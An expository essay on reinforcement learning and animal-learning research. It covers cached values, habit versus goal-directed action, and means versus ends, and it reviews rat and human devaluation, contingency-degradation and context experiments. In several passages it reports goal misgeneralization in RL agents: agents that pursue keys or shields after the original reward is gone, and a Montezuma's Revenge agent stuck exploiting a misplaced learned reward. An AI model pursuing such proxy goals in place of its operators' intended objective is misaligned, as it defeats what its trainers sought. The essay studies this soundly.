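# When a Cached Value Is an End in Itself: Pursuit by New Means, Habit and Terminal Value

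## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents, living or artificial, learn from reward what to do. These agents often come to seek things that carry no reward themselves and that mattered at first only because reward tended to follow them. Suppose an agent is in a maze that contains keys and locked treasure chests. It gets a reward for opening a chest, which requires a key, but not for picking up the key. After enough training, the agent heads for keys quickly and reliably. It goes on fetching them even after someone removes every chest from the maze.

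One reading is that the agent has acquired a new end and now pursues keys whether or not treasure follows. The other is that it is acting out of habit. Training built a routine that used to lead to treasure, and the routine still runs because nothing has stopped it, much as someone who has changed jobs may set off one morning for the old office. Watching the agent in its training maze can't distinguish the two readings, since both predict that it will walk to the same key. A proposed mark of a new end is that the agent pursues the thing in new situations, by routes that never earned it a reward. One test is to block the usual corridor and see whether the agent stops there or finds another way round.

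Agents of roughly this kind exist. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained some in mazes of keys and chests, an idea they credit to Barnett (2019). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that keeps picking up shields after the monsters they guarded against are gone. Below, the key is the *candidate end*, the thing whose status is in question, and the treasure is the *original end*, the further outcome that first made keys worth having.

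### How value travels back from the treasure to the key

Reward, in the technical sense, is a number that the agent receives at each step: 1 for opening a chest, perhaps, and 0 for everything else. The agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible over time. Most formulations count later reward for less than earlier reward, which they do by adding up

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a treasure worth 1 that arrives on the third step contributes 0.81.

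The *value* of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards. Reward and value easily come apart. Holding a key brings a reward of zero, yet its value is high so long as there is a chest nearby. An agent could work out such values afresh at every choice, but for that it would need to know the maze and search through it. A cheaper method is to store an estimate for each state and correct it a little after every step:

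V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s′ the state it has just reached; r is the reward it received on the way; V(s) and V(s′) are the stored estimates for the two states; γ is the discount factor, as before; and α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The term in brackets is a prediction error, the difference between the stored estimate for s and the agent's new estimate one step later, which uses slightly more information.

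Suppose that the agent passes through two states, "no key" and "holding the key", and then opens the chest for a reward of 1, which ends the run. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both value estimates start at zero. On the first run only the value of "holding the key" changes, to 0.5, because the step from "no key" led to a state that still had a value of zero. On the second run that step leads to a state with a value of 0.5, so "no key" rises to 0.225, while "holding the key" rises to 0.75. With more runs, "holding the key" approaches 1 and "no key" approaches 0.9. All of the value of "no key" comes from the value of "holding the key", because no reward ever directly follows "no key".

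This happens because r and γV(s′) are both added inside the bracket, so a rewarded step and a step into a highly valued state can have the same effect on the update. The key can therefore help teach the agent what to do, much as a reward would. Psychologists call a stimulus that works this way in animals a *conditioned reinforcer*. It starts out neutral but, after being paired with reward, can itself strengthen an action that produces it.

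A *cached value* is an estimate that the agent stores and reads off when it chooses. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the neuroscience of choice, stress that cached values summarise past reward and are no longer connected to the outcomes they predict. The key's value of 1 includes no information about chests. Removing the chests therefore leaves that value unchanged until the agent picks up a key and gets nothing for it. In the example, the value drops to 0.5 after one such disappointment and to 0.25 after a second. Under this rule, an agent that keeps learning will lose interest in useless keys fairly soon, but one whose learning stopped before the chests disappeared will keep the old value for good. So when an agent persists with something useless, it matters a great deal whether it has had any chance to learn that the thing is useless.

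### Values on actions and values on states

The agent can attach a cached value to an action in a place (0.9 for going left at this junction) or to a state (1 for holding the key). In the familiar maze, both values favor going left. They favor different routes when the left-hand corridor is blocked and a ladder on the right now leads to the key.

The entry for "go left" doesn't help here, because it favors a move that no longer works, and there is no entry for climbing. The value of holding the key still applies because it never depended on how the agent got the key. Any route that ends with the agent holding the key ends in a state worth 1, so only the value on the state can guide a new route.

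It needs some help to do so. A state's value does not by itself pick out an action, and the agent must also have some way of telling that the ladder leads to the key. That takes a learned model of the world, something like a map, which predicts where each move will take it. Given a map and a value for the key, the agent can choose the ladder before it has ever climbed it. Without a map it can only blunder up the ladder by chance; the update rule will then credit the climb at once, though no chest has been opened. (An agent that stores only action values can manage this slower kind of learning too, since the value of its best action with a key in hand can stand in for V(s′). What it cannot do is prefer the ladder beforehand.)

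Strictly, a state is the agent's whole situation, including its position, so a value for "holding a key in this particular corridor" is nearly as local as a value for turning left. For the value to carry over to a new maze, the agent must attach it to something both mazes share. Artificial agents sometimes do this. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then another. They found that values learnt for features of the first object persisted through the second stage of training and influenced choices in mazes the agents had never seen.

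### Habits, and actions that aim at something

Dolan and Dayan call an action *goal-directed* only if it reflects knowledge of what it brings about and the agent wants that result at the moment of choice. A *habit* meets neither condition, because a familiar situation triggers it whatever its outcome is now worth and whether or not it still causes that outcome. For example, someone who drives to their old office out of habit has not judged that it is a good place to be.

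Experimenters have a test for each condition. In *outcome devaluation*, they make an outcome worthless after training and then check whether the agent still acts to get it. They usually check this in an *extinction test*, where no outcomes arrive, so the agent can't learn anything new about them. In *contingency degradation*, they deliver the outcome as often without the action as with it and check whether the agent stops acting. According to Drummond and Niv (2024), a rat that is working for the outcome should stop once its action no longer makes a difference.

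Reinforcement learning has its own pair of terms, which Dolan and Dayan match to the psychologists' terms. In *model-based control*, the agent chooses by simulating consequences with a learned model. It runs through possible sequences of moves and values each outcome by what it is worth to the agent now. If the agent learns that the treasure is gone, its choice changes immediately. In *model-free control*, the agent chooses by cached values, which is much faster and needs no model but relies on old information. The match between model-free control and habit is a theory about how habits work, and the definition of habit does not depend on it, since repetition alone might establish a response without any stored value.

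Calling an action goal-directed leaves open whether its goal is a means or an end. The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse being goal-directed with pursuing something for its own sake. Walking to the shop for a battery is clearly goal-directed, but hardly anyone wants batteries for their own sake.

### Means and ends

Something has *instrumental value* for an agent when it leads to something else the agent values. It has *terminal value* when the agent values it for its own sake, and so still seeks it without expecting it to lead to anything else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a keys-and-chests task in which keys have no intrinsic value under the training goal and matter only because chests need them. It compares this goal with a proxy goal that rewards keys for their own sake. Even an agent that cares only about chests may sensibly make a short detour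 for a spare key, so seeking keys is not by itself evidence that an agent values them terminally.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, tie the distinction to the two quantities in the update rule. On their account, reward expresses terminal goals, while a state with little reward but high value is an instrumental goal. They are concerned that a reward function an AI system learns from human choices can represent as an end something people value as a means, but their central example shows more generally what changes when value is treated as reward.

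The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, and either stay or go on to a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state for a long wait. Under the true rewards, the best policy passes through the instrumental goal without staying. If the instrumental goal is instead assigned a reward of M/20 and the wait lasts about a hundred steps, repeating the full circuit gives roughly M/100 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives M/20 per step. The best policy under the altered rewards is therefore to stay there forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to cross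 a ladder to reach a key. The agent was trained on a learned reward function that gave reward where it should only have been expected later, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

The distinction is harder to draw for an agent's own cached values because "expects" can mean two things. A stored value of 1 on the key began as a forecast of reward, and an agent that acts on it expects something in the thin sense that the number is high. But the agent's computation doesn't include the chest, and in that sense it expects nothing beyond the key. One could describe the agent as seeking the key for its own sake or as seeking treasure with out-of-date information, and the number alone fits either description.

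### What training measured and what the agent pursues

"Goal" can mean the measure that training used to score the agent, or a state of the world that the agent's learned policy (its rule for choosing actions) steers towards. The trainers rewarded chests, so chests are the goal in the first sense, but this doesn't establish that the policy treats chests as the goal and keys as the means. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the *intended objective*, the reward that training maximised, and the *behavioural objective*, the reward that the agent appears to maximise when its surroundings change.

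They illustrate this with human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people by and large care more about food and love. We wouldn't infer from this that a hungry person wants dinner as a means to having descendants. Selection explains how the appetite arose, but it doesn't settle what the person wants. In the same way, a scoring rule that counted only chests explains why the agent came to seek keys, but it leaves open whether the agent now seeks them as means, as ends, or only out of habit.

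### Two questions and four cases

Two questions about the agent's behaviour remain. The first is whether the agent pursues the candidate end by new means. In the *novel-means test*, the experimenter closes the trained route, or offers another, and checks whether the agent takes a route that has never earned it a reward. The second is whether the agent still pursues the candidate end when the original end has become worthless. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, so there are four possible cases.

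| | Drops the key when treasure is worthless | Still seeks the key when treasure is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds new routes to the key** | Ordinary instrumental goal, or subgoal | Where an end in itself belongs |
| **Uses only the trained route** | Rigid routine that still depends on its payoff | Habit |

The bottom left-hand case, the least familiar, is someone who knows only one way to the bakery and would be lost if the road closed, but who stays at home on the day the bakery is shut. Keys valued for their own sake would have to fall in the top right-hand case, but other things might too. For example, an agent with a good map and a stale value for the key would behave the same way for a time.

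The top left-hand case bears most directly on the proposed mark. Suppose that an agent wants treasure, knows that chests need keys, and has a map of the maze. If its usual corridor is blocked, it will take the ladder to the key, even though taking the ladder has never been rewarded, because it needs the key to get the treasure. If it is told that the chests are empty, it will leave the key behind. The agent found a new route to the key even though the key was only a means to the treasure. Pursuit by new means can therefore at most distinguish ends and subgoals from habits. To tell whether the key is an end or a subgoal, we have to test whether the agent still pursues it when it no longer leads to anything else the agent wants.

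## Rats that keep pressing for food made worthless

Pressing a lever is to a laboratory rat roughly what fetching keys is to the agent in the maze. The lever itself isn't food, but pressing it has led to food. For more than forty years, psychologists have made the food worthless to rats and then observed whether they keep pressing.

They do this because ordinary pressing, like the agent's behaviour in its training maze, fits both explanations. A hungry rat may be pressing to eat, or the sight of the lever may merely trigger the press, as a puff of air triggers a blink.

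### How the experiment works

The experimenter puts a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever that delivers food pellets and leaves it there until it presses readily. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing while the rat has no access to the lever. One way is to let the rat eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After several such pairings, it eats far fewer pellets. Another way is to let the rat eat as many pellets as it likes shortly before the test, so that it is temporarily full. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses while delivering no food.

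The rat falls ill after eating the pellets while the lever is absent, so it never experiences a press that leads to illness. The update rule for cached values corrects the estimate only for what the agent has just done, so the illness doesn't change the cached value of pressing. A rat that chooses by that value should press as much as before. To press less, it has to combine its earlier knowledge that pressing brings these pellets with its later knowledge that they are disgusting.

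Extinction is essential because a test with food would ruin this inference. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat with only a cached value would press, get a nasty pellet and lower its estimate a little. It would soon press less than a rat whose pellets were still good, just like a rat that had worked everything out beforehand. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) saw this happen in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. They made rats ill after a sugar solution, and in extinction the rats kept performing one of the actions they had learnt for it as much as before. When they brought the solution back, the rats quickly cut down on that action as well.

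Because the test provides no food, pressing declines in every group. But if rats whose food was made worthless press less from the start than rats whose food is still good, the difference must come from something they knew before the test.

### Moderate practice, long practice and loose connections

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, first obtained the effect using illness. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction than the controls.

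The control group makes this convincing. Both groups had eaten both foods, been ill, and come to dislike one of the foods. If illness simply made rats sluggish, both groups should have slowed down equally. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The remaining difference was which food had been paired with illness, and that could affect pressing only if the rats had learnt which food the lever delivered.

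Heyes and Dickinson (1990) treat the two conditions for goal-directed action as criteria for explaining an animal's behavior by its beliefs and desires. The *belief criterion* is that the animal knows the action causes the outcome, and the *desire criterion* is that it currently wants that outcome. Both are needed, because someone who wants coffee but doesn't know what the button does isn't pressing it for coffee, and neither is someone who knows what it does but dislikes coffee. Devaluation mainly tests desire. It also gives some evidence of belief, since the rat must at least connect the lever with the food, but experiments that break the causal link test belief more directly.

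More practice changed the result in an experiment by Adams (1982), described in *Action Slips in Food Choices* by Wood, Seabrooke and Mitchell. Adams trained rats with either 100 or 500 presses rewarded with sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with illness for half of the rats. After 100 rewarded presses, these rats pressed less in extinction than the others. After 500, they kept pressing, and the pairing with illness made no significant difference.

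Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-practised rat keeps pressing for worthless food because it no longer experiences pressing and food varying together, not because repetition itself stamps the action in. The rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it seldom finds out what happens when it presses more or less than usual.

If so, a schedule that hides the connection between pressing and food from the start should produce the same insensitivity with much less practice. On a *ratio* schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so at one pellet for every ten presses, a rat that presses five times as much eats five times as much. On an *interval* schedule, food depends on when the rat presses. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, used an interval schedule that divided time into six-second cycles and gave the first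 press in each cycle a one-in-ten chance of earning a pellet. A rat would earn an average of one pellet a minute whether it pressed once or five times per cycle.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that interval schedules make rats insensitive sooner than ratio schedules do, and Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues treat this as settled in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. They also note that rats don't become insensitive when they learn two actions for two different foods. Dickinson's proposal can accommodate this, because a rat with two actions available spends time away from each and can notice that the corresponding food stops coming. Still, the laboratory habit requires rather special conditions, with one lever, one food and preferably a loose connection between them.

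### Even a goal-directed rat relies on a stored value

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing in extinction unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't short of food. This is surprising, because one would expect a rat that learnt to press for food while hungry to slow down once it is full, at least if its training was moderate enough to leave it goal-directed.

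The same holds in the other direction. Rats that learn to press when well fed don't immediately press more when hungry. They first have to eat the pellets while hungry (Burton and Balleine, 2022, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*). In this process, called *incentive learning*, an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Similarly, a person who always orders a heavy stew in winter might order it again in a heatwave and realize only after starting to eat that it was a mistake.

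Burton and Balleine describe an experiment that shows how specific the learning is. Hungry rats learnt to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Thirst should make a liquid more attractive than dry pellets, but the rats increased the action that earned the sugar solution only if they had first drunk some while thirsty, away from the lever and chain. It's hard to see how that drink could have affected their use of the lever and chain unless the rats knew which action led to it and kept a separate record of how good it was.

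Illness seems to work in a similar way. Balleine and colleagues review experiments in which a single bout of illness after the sugar solution did not change lever pressing until the rats had tasted the solution again. On their account, the illness leaves a latent connection, and the rat must drink the solution again to learn that it is now nasty. But Rescorla's (1992, 1994) rats pressed or pulled less for a food after one pairing with illness, even though they never tasted it again.

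Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between the action and the food explained the disagreement. In Rescorla's chambers the rats could get at the food freely, whereas in the earlier experiments they had to press the lever and then push open a panel. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, in a fixed order, for a sugar solution. Some rats had to press first and others had to pull first. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after drinking, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. In extinction the next day, the rats that had been ill straight away performed the action nearest the drink less often than the others did, but the two groups performed the earlier action equally often. In a second experiment, every rat became ill immediately and half then tasted the sugar solution again.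 Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but had no further effect on the later one.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick change near the food to a Pavlovian process, a learned but reflex-like attraction that weakens as soon as the food loses its value. Such reflexes can adjust quickly when the body's needs change, while planned actions adjust more slowly. The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells a study by Robinson and Berridge (2013) in which rats learnt that a metal rod signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. Once the experimenters had made them short of salt, the rats went straight to the rod and gnawed it, before they had tasted any salt water in that state.

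This complicates the contrast between a cached value and a value worked out afresh. A goal-directed rat works something out by combining "pressing brings pellets" with "pellets are good". But "pellets are good" is itself a stored estimate, which the rat uses without checking its current bodily state, and it can be out of date. The habitual rat and the goal-directed rat may therefore both be relying on old information, the first about the press and the second about the pellets. Unlike a tendency to press this lever, a value stored on the pellets could guide the rat to them by another route, as with the key in the maze.

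So a stale value isn't a sign of habit. A rat that has never eaten pellets while sated will still press for them when sated, but it would stop if it learned that it has no use for them in that state.

Satiety also complicates the test, because a full rat may press less even when it is pressing out of habit. When Dickinson and colleagues trained rats for much longer, the sated ones pressed somewhat less than the hungry ones whether or not they had ever eaten pellets while sated. Burton and Balleine think hunger drives habits directly, as it drives reflexes. Experimenters usually deal with this problem by comparing rats that have filled up on the food they worked for with rats that have filled up on something else.

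### Habits that fail to appear, or appear too early

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported producing habits in people. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, over either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both.

That study had 31 participants. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) later tried to produce habits by overtraining in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, and failed every time. In one of them, 74 students learnt to press foot pedals to cancel an unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. Responses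 to that wrist's signal fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist still at risk, and the longer practice made no significant difference. In a version with loud noises, participants had 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal, and the group with the most practice adjusted no worse than the group with the least.

De Wit and colleagues also tried a game with coins, in which a stock-market crash made some currencies worthless. Participants practised some responses 32 times and others 160 times, but the extra practice didn't lead to more slips. Two further experiments followed Tricomi's procedure, and neither reproduced the original result.

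These failures are evidence against the idea that a few days' repetition reliably turns human action into habit, but I don't think they cast much doubt on whether people form habits in general.

Ninety-six trials is far less practice than years of driving to the same office, and de Wit and colleagues accept that even longer training might have produced a habit. Someone who has just watched an experimenter unplug an electrode also has good reason to think about what they are doing.

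Later studies suggest that averages and simple counts of responses can miss habits. Pool and colleagues (2021), in a study across several laboratories, again found no general effect of longer training. But Watson and colleagues report that the participants fell into distinct clusters. About a third responded clearly more for the food they still wanted, while about two thirds responded roughly equally for both foods. Yet the average difference was large enough for a standard analysis to class the whole sample as goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, people with more worry and discontent became insensitive to the food's loss of value sooner.

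Luque and colleagues (2020) looked at reaction times instead. In the task, as Wood and colleagues describe it, one response to each picture earned a valuable diamond and another earned a less valuable one. The experimenters then made some of the valuable diamonds worthless, so it made sense to switch to the other response. People slowed down when they switched, particularly after long training and under time pressure. Apparently they still had some tendency to make the old response, even though they managed to resist it.

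The rat results are also less tidy than the usual account, in which pressing starts out goal-directed and later becomes a habit. Iguchi and colleagues tested rats after 2, 8, 16 or 31 daily sessions on their interval schedule, and devalued the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill. They also gave the rats a choice between the familiar lever and one that had never produced a pellet.

| Sessions of training | Presses less for spoiled pellets | Prefers the trained lever |
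|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No |
| 8 | No | Yes |
| 16 | Yes | Yes |
| 31 | No | Yes |

Sensitivity appeared only in the middle of training. The rats with two sessions of training are very unlikely to have had a lever habit, since they pressed the unfamiliar lever about as readily as the trained one. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that these rats were still exploring. They also acknowledge that other laboratories have found sensitivity after much less training, and that their strain of rat may learn slowly. The result after 31 sessions comes from only ten rats, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference existed.

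Whether a rat's pressing looks goal-directed can also depend on how the food is made worthless. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, used a lever that slid into the chamber at the start of each trial and delivered a reward after five presses. Rats that worked for grain pellets pressed less after filling up on pellets, even after 43 sessions, whereas rats that worked for a sugar solution did not adjust. By this test, the pellet rats were goal-directed. But when the experimenters used illness to devalue the pellets, rats with the same kind of training kept pressing. Watson and colleagues mention a possible reason. A full stomach changes the rat's situation, which may disrupt a habit that illness a few days earlier would not.

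### Reasons to keep pressing other than habit

Experimenters infer a habit when making the food worthless doesn't reduce pressing. But pressing could continue for many other reasons. The rat may be confused, or may not have learnt what the lever delivers. It may notice that food has stopped coming and start trying things out. Watson and colleagues add that animal studies are often small, so they can easily miss a real difference. The length of the test also matters, because the gap between groups tends to shrink as pressing declines.

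Another possibility is that the agent is pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter devalued. In experiments that de Wit and others ran from 2007 onwards, people pressed keys that produced pictures of fruit and earned points. In the hardest condition, the same fruit served as the signal for one response and the outcome of the other. Participants in that condition could not avoid a fruit after the experimenters had devalued it, and the researchers took their earlier, very accurate responses to be habits. De Houwer and colleagues (2018) showed that the participants had been working for the points. Changing the value of the points altered behaviour equally in all conditions. The experimenters had focused on the fruit and mistaken the pursuit of points for behaviour without a goal.

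De Wit and colleagues raise a related doubt about psychiatric research. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do worse than others on devaluation tests, which some researchers attribute to overactive habits. If longer training doesn't affect performance on these tests, the cause may instead be weak goal-directed control, because a failure to plan can produce the same persistent response as a strong habit.

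There are decent replies, and the most instructive come from studies of the brain. Watson and colleagues review experiments on the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. When researchers disable its outer part, rats press less for spoiled food even after training that makes other rats insensitive to the food's loss of value. The training therefore does give a rat the opportunity to learn what the lever delivers, and something in the intact brain seems to take over from this knowledge. Damage to the inner part makes rats insensitive, but that finding, taken alone, is what we'd expect from a simple loss of planning.

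Gremel and Costa (2013) trained the same mice to press the same lever for the same pellets in two settings, one with a ratio schedule and one with an interval schedule. Their pressing was goal-directed in the ratio setting and habitual in the interval setting. Ignorance of what the lever delivers can't easily explain the habitual pressing, because each mouse showed in the ratio setting that it knew.

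Wood and colleagues looked for a direct effect of habit on behaviour, instead of inferring a habit from the absence of a difference. Students learnt to push a joystick one way when the screen turned blue and the other way when it turned green, to earn points towards jellybeans or Pringles. In the test, a picture told them which snack they could now earn. They then had to wait for the screen to change colour before responding, but ignore which colour it was. They made more errors when the colour had been paired with the wrong response. Wood and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 80% in the test, so the remaining students are unlikely to have misunderstood the task. The more natural explanation seems to be that the colour briefly drew them towards the response they had learnt for it, though some may have forgotten the picture during the wait and used the colour as a hint.

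A drop in pressing during a devaluation test is therefore easier to interpret than continued pressing. If pressing falls in a well-controlled test, the rat must have known something about what the lever brings and used that knowledge. Habit is only one possible explanation for continued pressing, but it becomes a good one when the rat clearly prefers the trained lever, eats little of the devalued food when offered it, and has shown elsewhere that it knows where the food comes from.

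### From the lever to the food

If a moderately trained rat stops pressing the lever when the food is spoiled, it was pressing only as a means to the food. A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret, even when we know it isn't ignorant or confused. It might be pressing out of habit, or it might conceivably have come to value pressing for its own sake. Few people would think the second likely, but the devaluation test can't rule it out because the lever stays in its usual place. We would have to move the lever and see whether the rat made an effort to reach it.

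The devaluation test doesn't show whether the rat wants the food for itself. Devaluation lowers the food's value, and ends can lose their value just as means can. Someone who eats oysters purely because they love them may never touch one again after getting sick from them once, but we wouldn't conclude that the oysters had been a means to something else. To find out whether food is a means, experimenters would have to leave it as attractive as before and take away whatever it is supposed to lead to, such as nourishment.

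The sated rat may not be such a case, even though it presses for pellets its body doesn't need. It presses less once it has eaten some of them while sated, so its earlier persistence may only have reflected an outdated estimate of how good the pellets would be. A rat could hold that kind of estimate about an end as easily as about a means.

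## Rats tested with a broken link between lever and food, or in a new chamber

Contingency degradation keeps the food attractive and makes the lever pointless, so it tests the belief criterion more directly than devaluation does.

### How much difference a press makes

Psychologists measure the link between an action and its outcome as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The first term is the probability that the outcome arrives in some short period if the animal acts, and the second is the probability that it arrives if the animal does nothing. When ΔP is zero, acting does not change the probability of the outcome.

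*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes twenty-minute sessions divided into one-second periods. The first press in a period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. If pellets come in no other way, ΔP is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. A rat that pressed in all 1,200 periods would earn about 60 pellets, a rat that pressed in half of them would earn about 30, and a rat that never pressed would earn none. To break the link, the experimenters also gave each period without a press a 1-in-20 chance of a pellet. ΔP is then 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and a rat gets about 60 pellets however often it presses.

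Food still follows a press as often as before. If food simply strengthened whatever the rat had just done, pressing should hold up well.

Rats press a lever less when pressing no longer makes reward more likely, at least after moderate training. Hammond (1980) raised the chance of unearned reward until it matched the chance of earned reward, and his rats pressed less. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, calls goal-directed action "exquisitely sensitive" to such changes. But a rat given free pellets may also press less because it is fuller or busy eating.

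Balleine and Dickinson (1998) gave rats two actions that earned different foods and broke the link between action and food for only one of them. The rats cut down on that action and kept up the other. In the cocaine study's version of this design, the experimenters delivered the same free pellets whichever lever was available, so fullness or distraction should have slowed pressing on both. A rat that tracked only the number of pellets would have had no reason to press either lever, because a pellet was equally likely in any second whether or not it pressed. Pressing the intact lever changed only the kind of pellet that arrived. To slow down on one lever and not the other, a rat seems to need to know which food each lever delivers.

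A rat needs time to discover that the link is broken, and it can do so only during the treatment itself. In *Updating of action–outcome associations*, control rats pressed significantly less in the third session than in the first. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* describes ten days of the treatment. In that time, a learner with only cached values could also come to press less, because each free pellet would raise its estimate for waiting until waiting looked as good as pressing (this is easy to check with simulated learners). A gradual decline in pressing is therefore weaker evidence of goal-directed action than an immediate drop during an extinction test after devaluation.

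According to Balleine, rats with long practice keep pressing after the link is broken, just as they do after the food is spoiled. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) are more guarded, citing evidence on both sides in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They also point out that the two tests can give different results. Rats with damage to hippocampal structures can fail to adjust when the link breaks but still press less for food they no longer like. Such a rat meets the desire criterion but apparently fails the belief criterion, so calling its behaviour simply habitual or goal-directed would be misleading.

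### Rewarding the animal for holding back

In *omission training*, the experimenter makes food more likely when the rat doesn't press than when it does, so ΔP is negative and each press reduces the food the rat gets on average. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing sooner than it would if pressing had no effect on food, and Balleine cites Davis and Bitterman (1971) as having shown this.

Omission looks like a more demanding test of habit, because persistence is harmful. Molinero and colleagues used it with students who pressed keys for coins over three days. During training, a response in a one-second window earned coins with probability 0.6, and doing nothing earned none. In the test, responding still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9, giving a ΔP of −0.3. Each student had practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for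 only six.

In the largest of their three experiments, with 147 students, responding fell from about 91% of the windows to 40% for the heavily practised response and 38% for the other. The extra practice made no significant difference in any experiment. This matches de Wit and colleagues' trouble producing habits by overtraining, although three days is again not very long.

Some students kept responding after the switch, but they also tended to believe that responding still produced coins. Those who believed this were acting sensibly on a mistake, not necessarily out of habit. The mistake is easy to make because coins follow 60% of responses both before and after the switch, so someone who responds in every window sees no change. Only a person who sometimes holds back can learn that holding back now earns more coins. The students were responding in about nine windows out of ten when the switch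 came, so some of them may have had little chance to notice.

A rat that presses steadily is in a similar position. It might also keep going to the lever because association with food has made the lever attractive, much as the salt-deprived rats went to the metal rod. So failing an omission test is weak evidence of habit unless the experimenter has checked that the animal knows the new arrangement.

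Passing an omission test doesn't prove that a person has no habit, either. Molinero and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith suggesting that people easily control a habit when the only choice is whether to respond. An omission test requires that kind of restraint, so a person may pass by suppressing a strong habit.

### The same lever in another chamber

In the tests so far, the animal stays in the chamber where it learnt to press the lever, surrounded by everything that might trigger the response. Moving it to a new chamber is another way to separate habit from pursuit. Thrailkill and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, tested how well each persists after the move.

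Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, a thesis from the same laboratory, describes the most relevant of Thrailkill and Bouton's experiments. The rats had either moderate or extensive practice at pressing a lever. Thrailkill and Bouton then made half of the rats averse to the pellets by pairing them with illness. They tested every rat without food, both in its training chamber and in a neutral chamber that it knew but had never pressed a lever in.

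All the rats pressed less in the neutral chamber. Among the moderately trained ones, though, the gap between rats that still liked the pellets and rats that didn't was as large there as in the old chamber. To use invented numbers, suppose the two kinds of rat press 20 and 12 times a minute in the old chamber and 15 and 7 times in the new one. The gap of 8, which depends on the food's value, stays the same, while pressing by the rats that no longer like the pellets falls from 12 to 7. Thrailkill and Bouton took these rats' pressing to be a habit that forms even with little training, and concluded that the move mainly weakens the habit.

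The extensively trained rats showed no gap in either chamber. Their habit therefore carried over to the new chamber in a weaker form, and goal-directed control didn't replace it.

Steinfeld's own experiments came out differently. His chambers were in separate rooms, had different floors and markings, and smelled of either vinegar or Vicks VapoRub. In one experiment, sixteen rats practiced in the first chamber for twelve sessions, enough to produce a habit by the laboratory's usual standards. On their first day of pressing in a second chamber, the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed clearly less than the others. This difference was absent on the next two days and when the rats returned to the first chamber. The habit seems to have given way to goal-directed control for a day and then come back, which Steinfeld found hard to explain.

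In two further experiments, rats had three sessions in chamber A to establish a goal-directed action, then twelve in chamber B to turn it into a habit. Steinfeld devalued the pellets in every chamber he planned to use and later confirmed that the rats refused them everywhere, so a failure of the aversion to take hold in B couldn't explain a habit there.

| Where the rats pressed | Less pressing for spoiled pellets? |
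|---|---|
| Chamber B, after long practice there | No significant difference |
| Chamber A, after short practice there | Yes |
| Chamber C, familiar but with no practice there | Yes |

The result in chamber C matters most because the rats had never pressed the lever there before. Rats returning to A might have been recalling how they used to press there. Leaving the place where the habit had formed was apparently enough to make pressing depend on the food's value again.

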